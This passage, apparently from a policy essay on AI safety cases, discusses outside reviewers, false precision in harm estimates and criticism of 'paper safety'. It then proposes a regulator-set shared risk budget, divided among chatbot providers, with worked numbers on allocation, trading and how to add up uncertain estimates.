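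Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers appoint people, including outsiders, to look for flaws ("defeaters") in the safety case. These reviewers could read a random sample of conversations without a list of problems to look for, and interview people who have stopped using the product. The reviewers will still miss some harms, so the developer should state which outcomes the safety case covers and not describe the product as safe in general.

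Another objection is that the numbers will look more certain than they are. A claim of "at most 800,000 people" depends on a retention rate and an allowance for interference that the developer largely guessed. Barrett and colleagues also found it difficult to assign probabilities to the parts of a safety case. They proposed replacing a panel of human experts with several language models, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. This would be a modest improvement, because the models could still make the same mistake every time.

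The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases more broadly, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues share part of his concern and warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case serves only to approve a decision already made. But they reply that a proper safety case requires developers to gather evidence about risks throughout development.

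The risk of false precision is a good reason to publish every step of the estimate, with a range for each, so that others can replace a guess with their own. A company that published no numbers would still be making assumptions about retention and interference when it released the chatbot, and outsiders couldn't check them. The limit is more useful for deciding whether a product is far below or far above a tolerable total than for settling close cases.

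### A shared risk budget

Products whose individual effects are acceptable can still have an unacceptable total effect. Companies' policies could make this worse. Google's policy allows it to treat the risk added by its model as low if other companies' models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI's allows it to relax its safeguards for a tracked risk if a competitor has released a comparable model without them. OpenAI must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. If every company judged its product against the others, each could find that it added little while the total remained high.

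Under a shared risk budget, a public body would first set a total for all providers and then divide it among them. Radiation protection works in a similar way. International recommendations limit each member of the public's exposure to 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together, and set a lower constraint for each source.

Dividing the budget among companies would be contentious. Suppose the public body allows 1,000 cases of some harm a year, keeps 200 in reserve for new companies and errors, and divides the other 800 by number of users. Company A, with a billion weekly users, would receive 727, and company B, with 100 million, would receive 73. If A causes 100 cases and B causes 1,000, B would have to prevent 927 of its cases. Dividing the budget by number of users rewards the safer company, whereas dividing it by past harm would reward B for having been careless.

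The public body could let companies trade their allowances. If B bought the 627 that A did not need, B could cause 700 cases and the total would still be 800. But almost all the harm would then fall on B's users. A trading scheme would need a separate limit on each person's risk, and it would probably be wrong to allow trading of allowances for harm to children or people with psychosis.

The body would also have to decide how to add up uncertain estimates. Suppose ten companies each estimate 50 cases, with an upper limit of 100. Adding the upper limits gives 1,000. If the companies' errors were independent, the upper limit for the total would be about 660, because all ten are unlikely to have underestimated. But they might all rely on the same assumption about how often a dangerous answer leads to harm. If that assumption were too low, every estimate would be too low, and 1,000 would be the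 safer figure.

No company can set such a budget for its competitors, and an agreement among the companies would leave the people at risk without a say. The body that sets it would need legal power over every large provider in its territory and access to comparable records from all of them. The European Commission is in a better position than most, because companies that sign the Code already have to assess the same four risks. A taskforce of signatories has also discussed combining companies' forecasts into a single industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Those forecasts estimate when models will reach dangerous capabilities, so the Commission would have to ask for new data, such as the number of users in the EU and a rate of harmful answers measured in the same way for every company. The reserve would have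 to cover open-weight models, whose use is hard to count.
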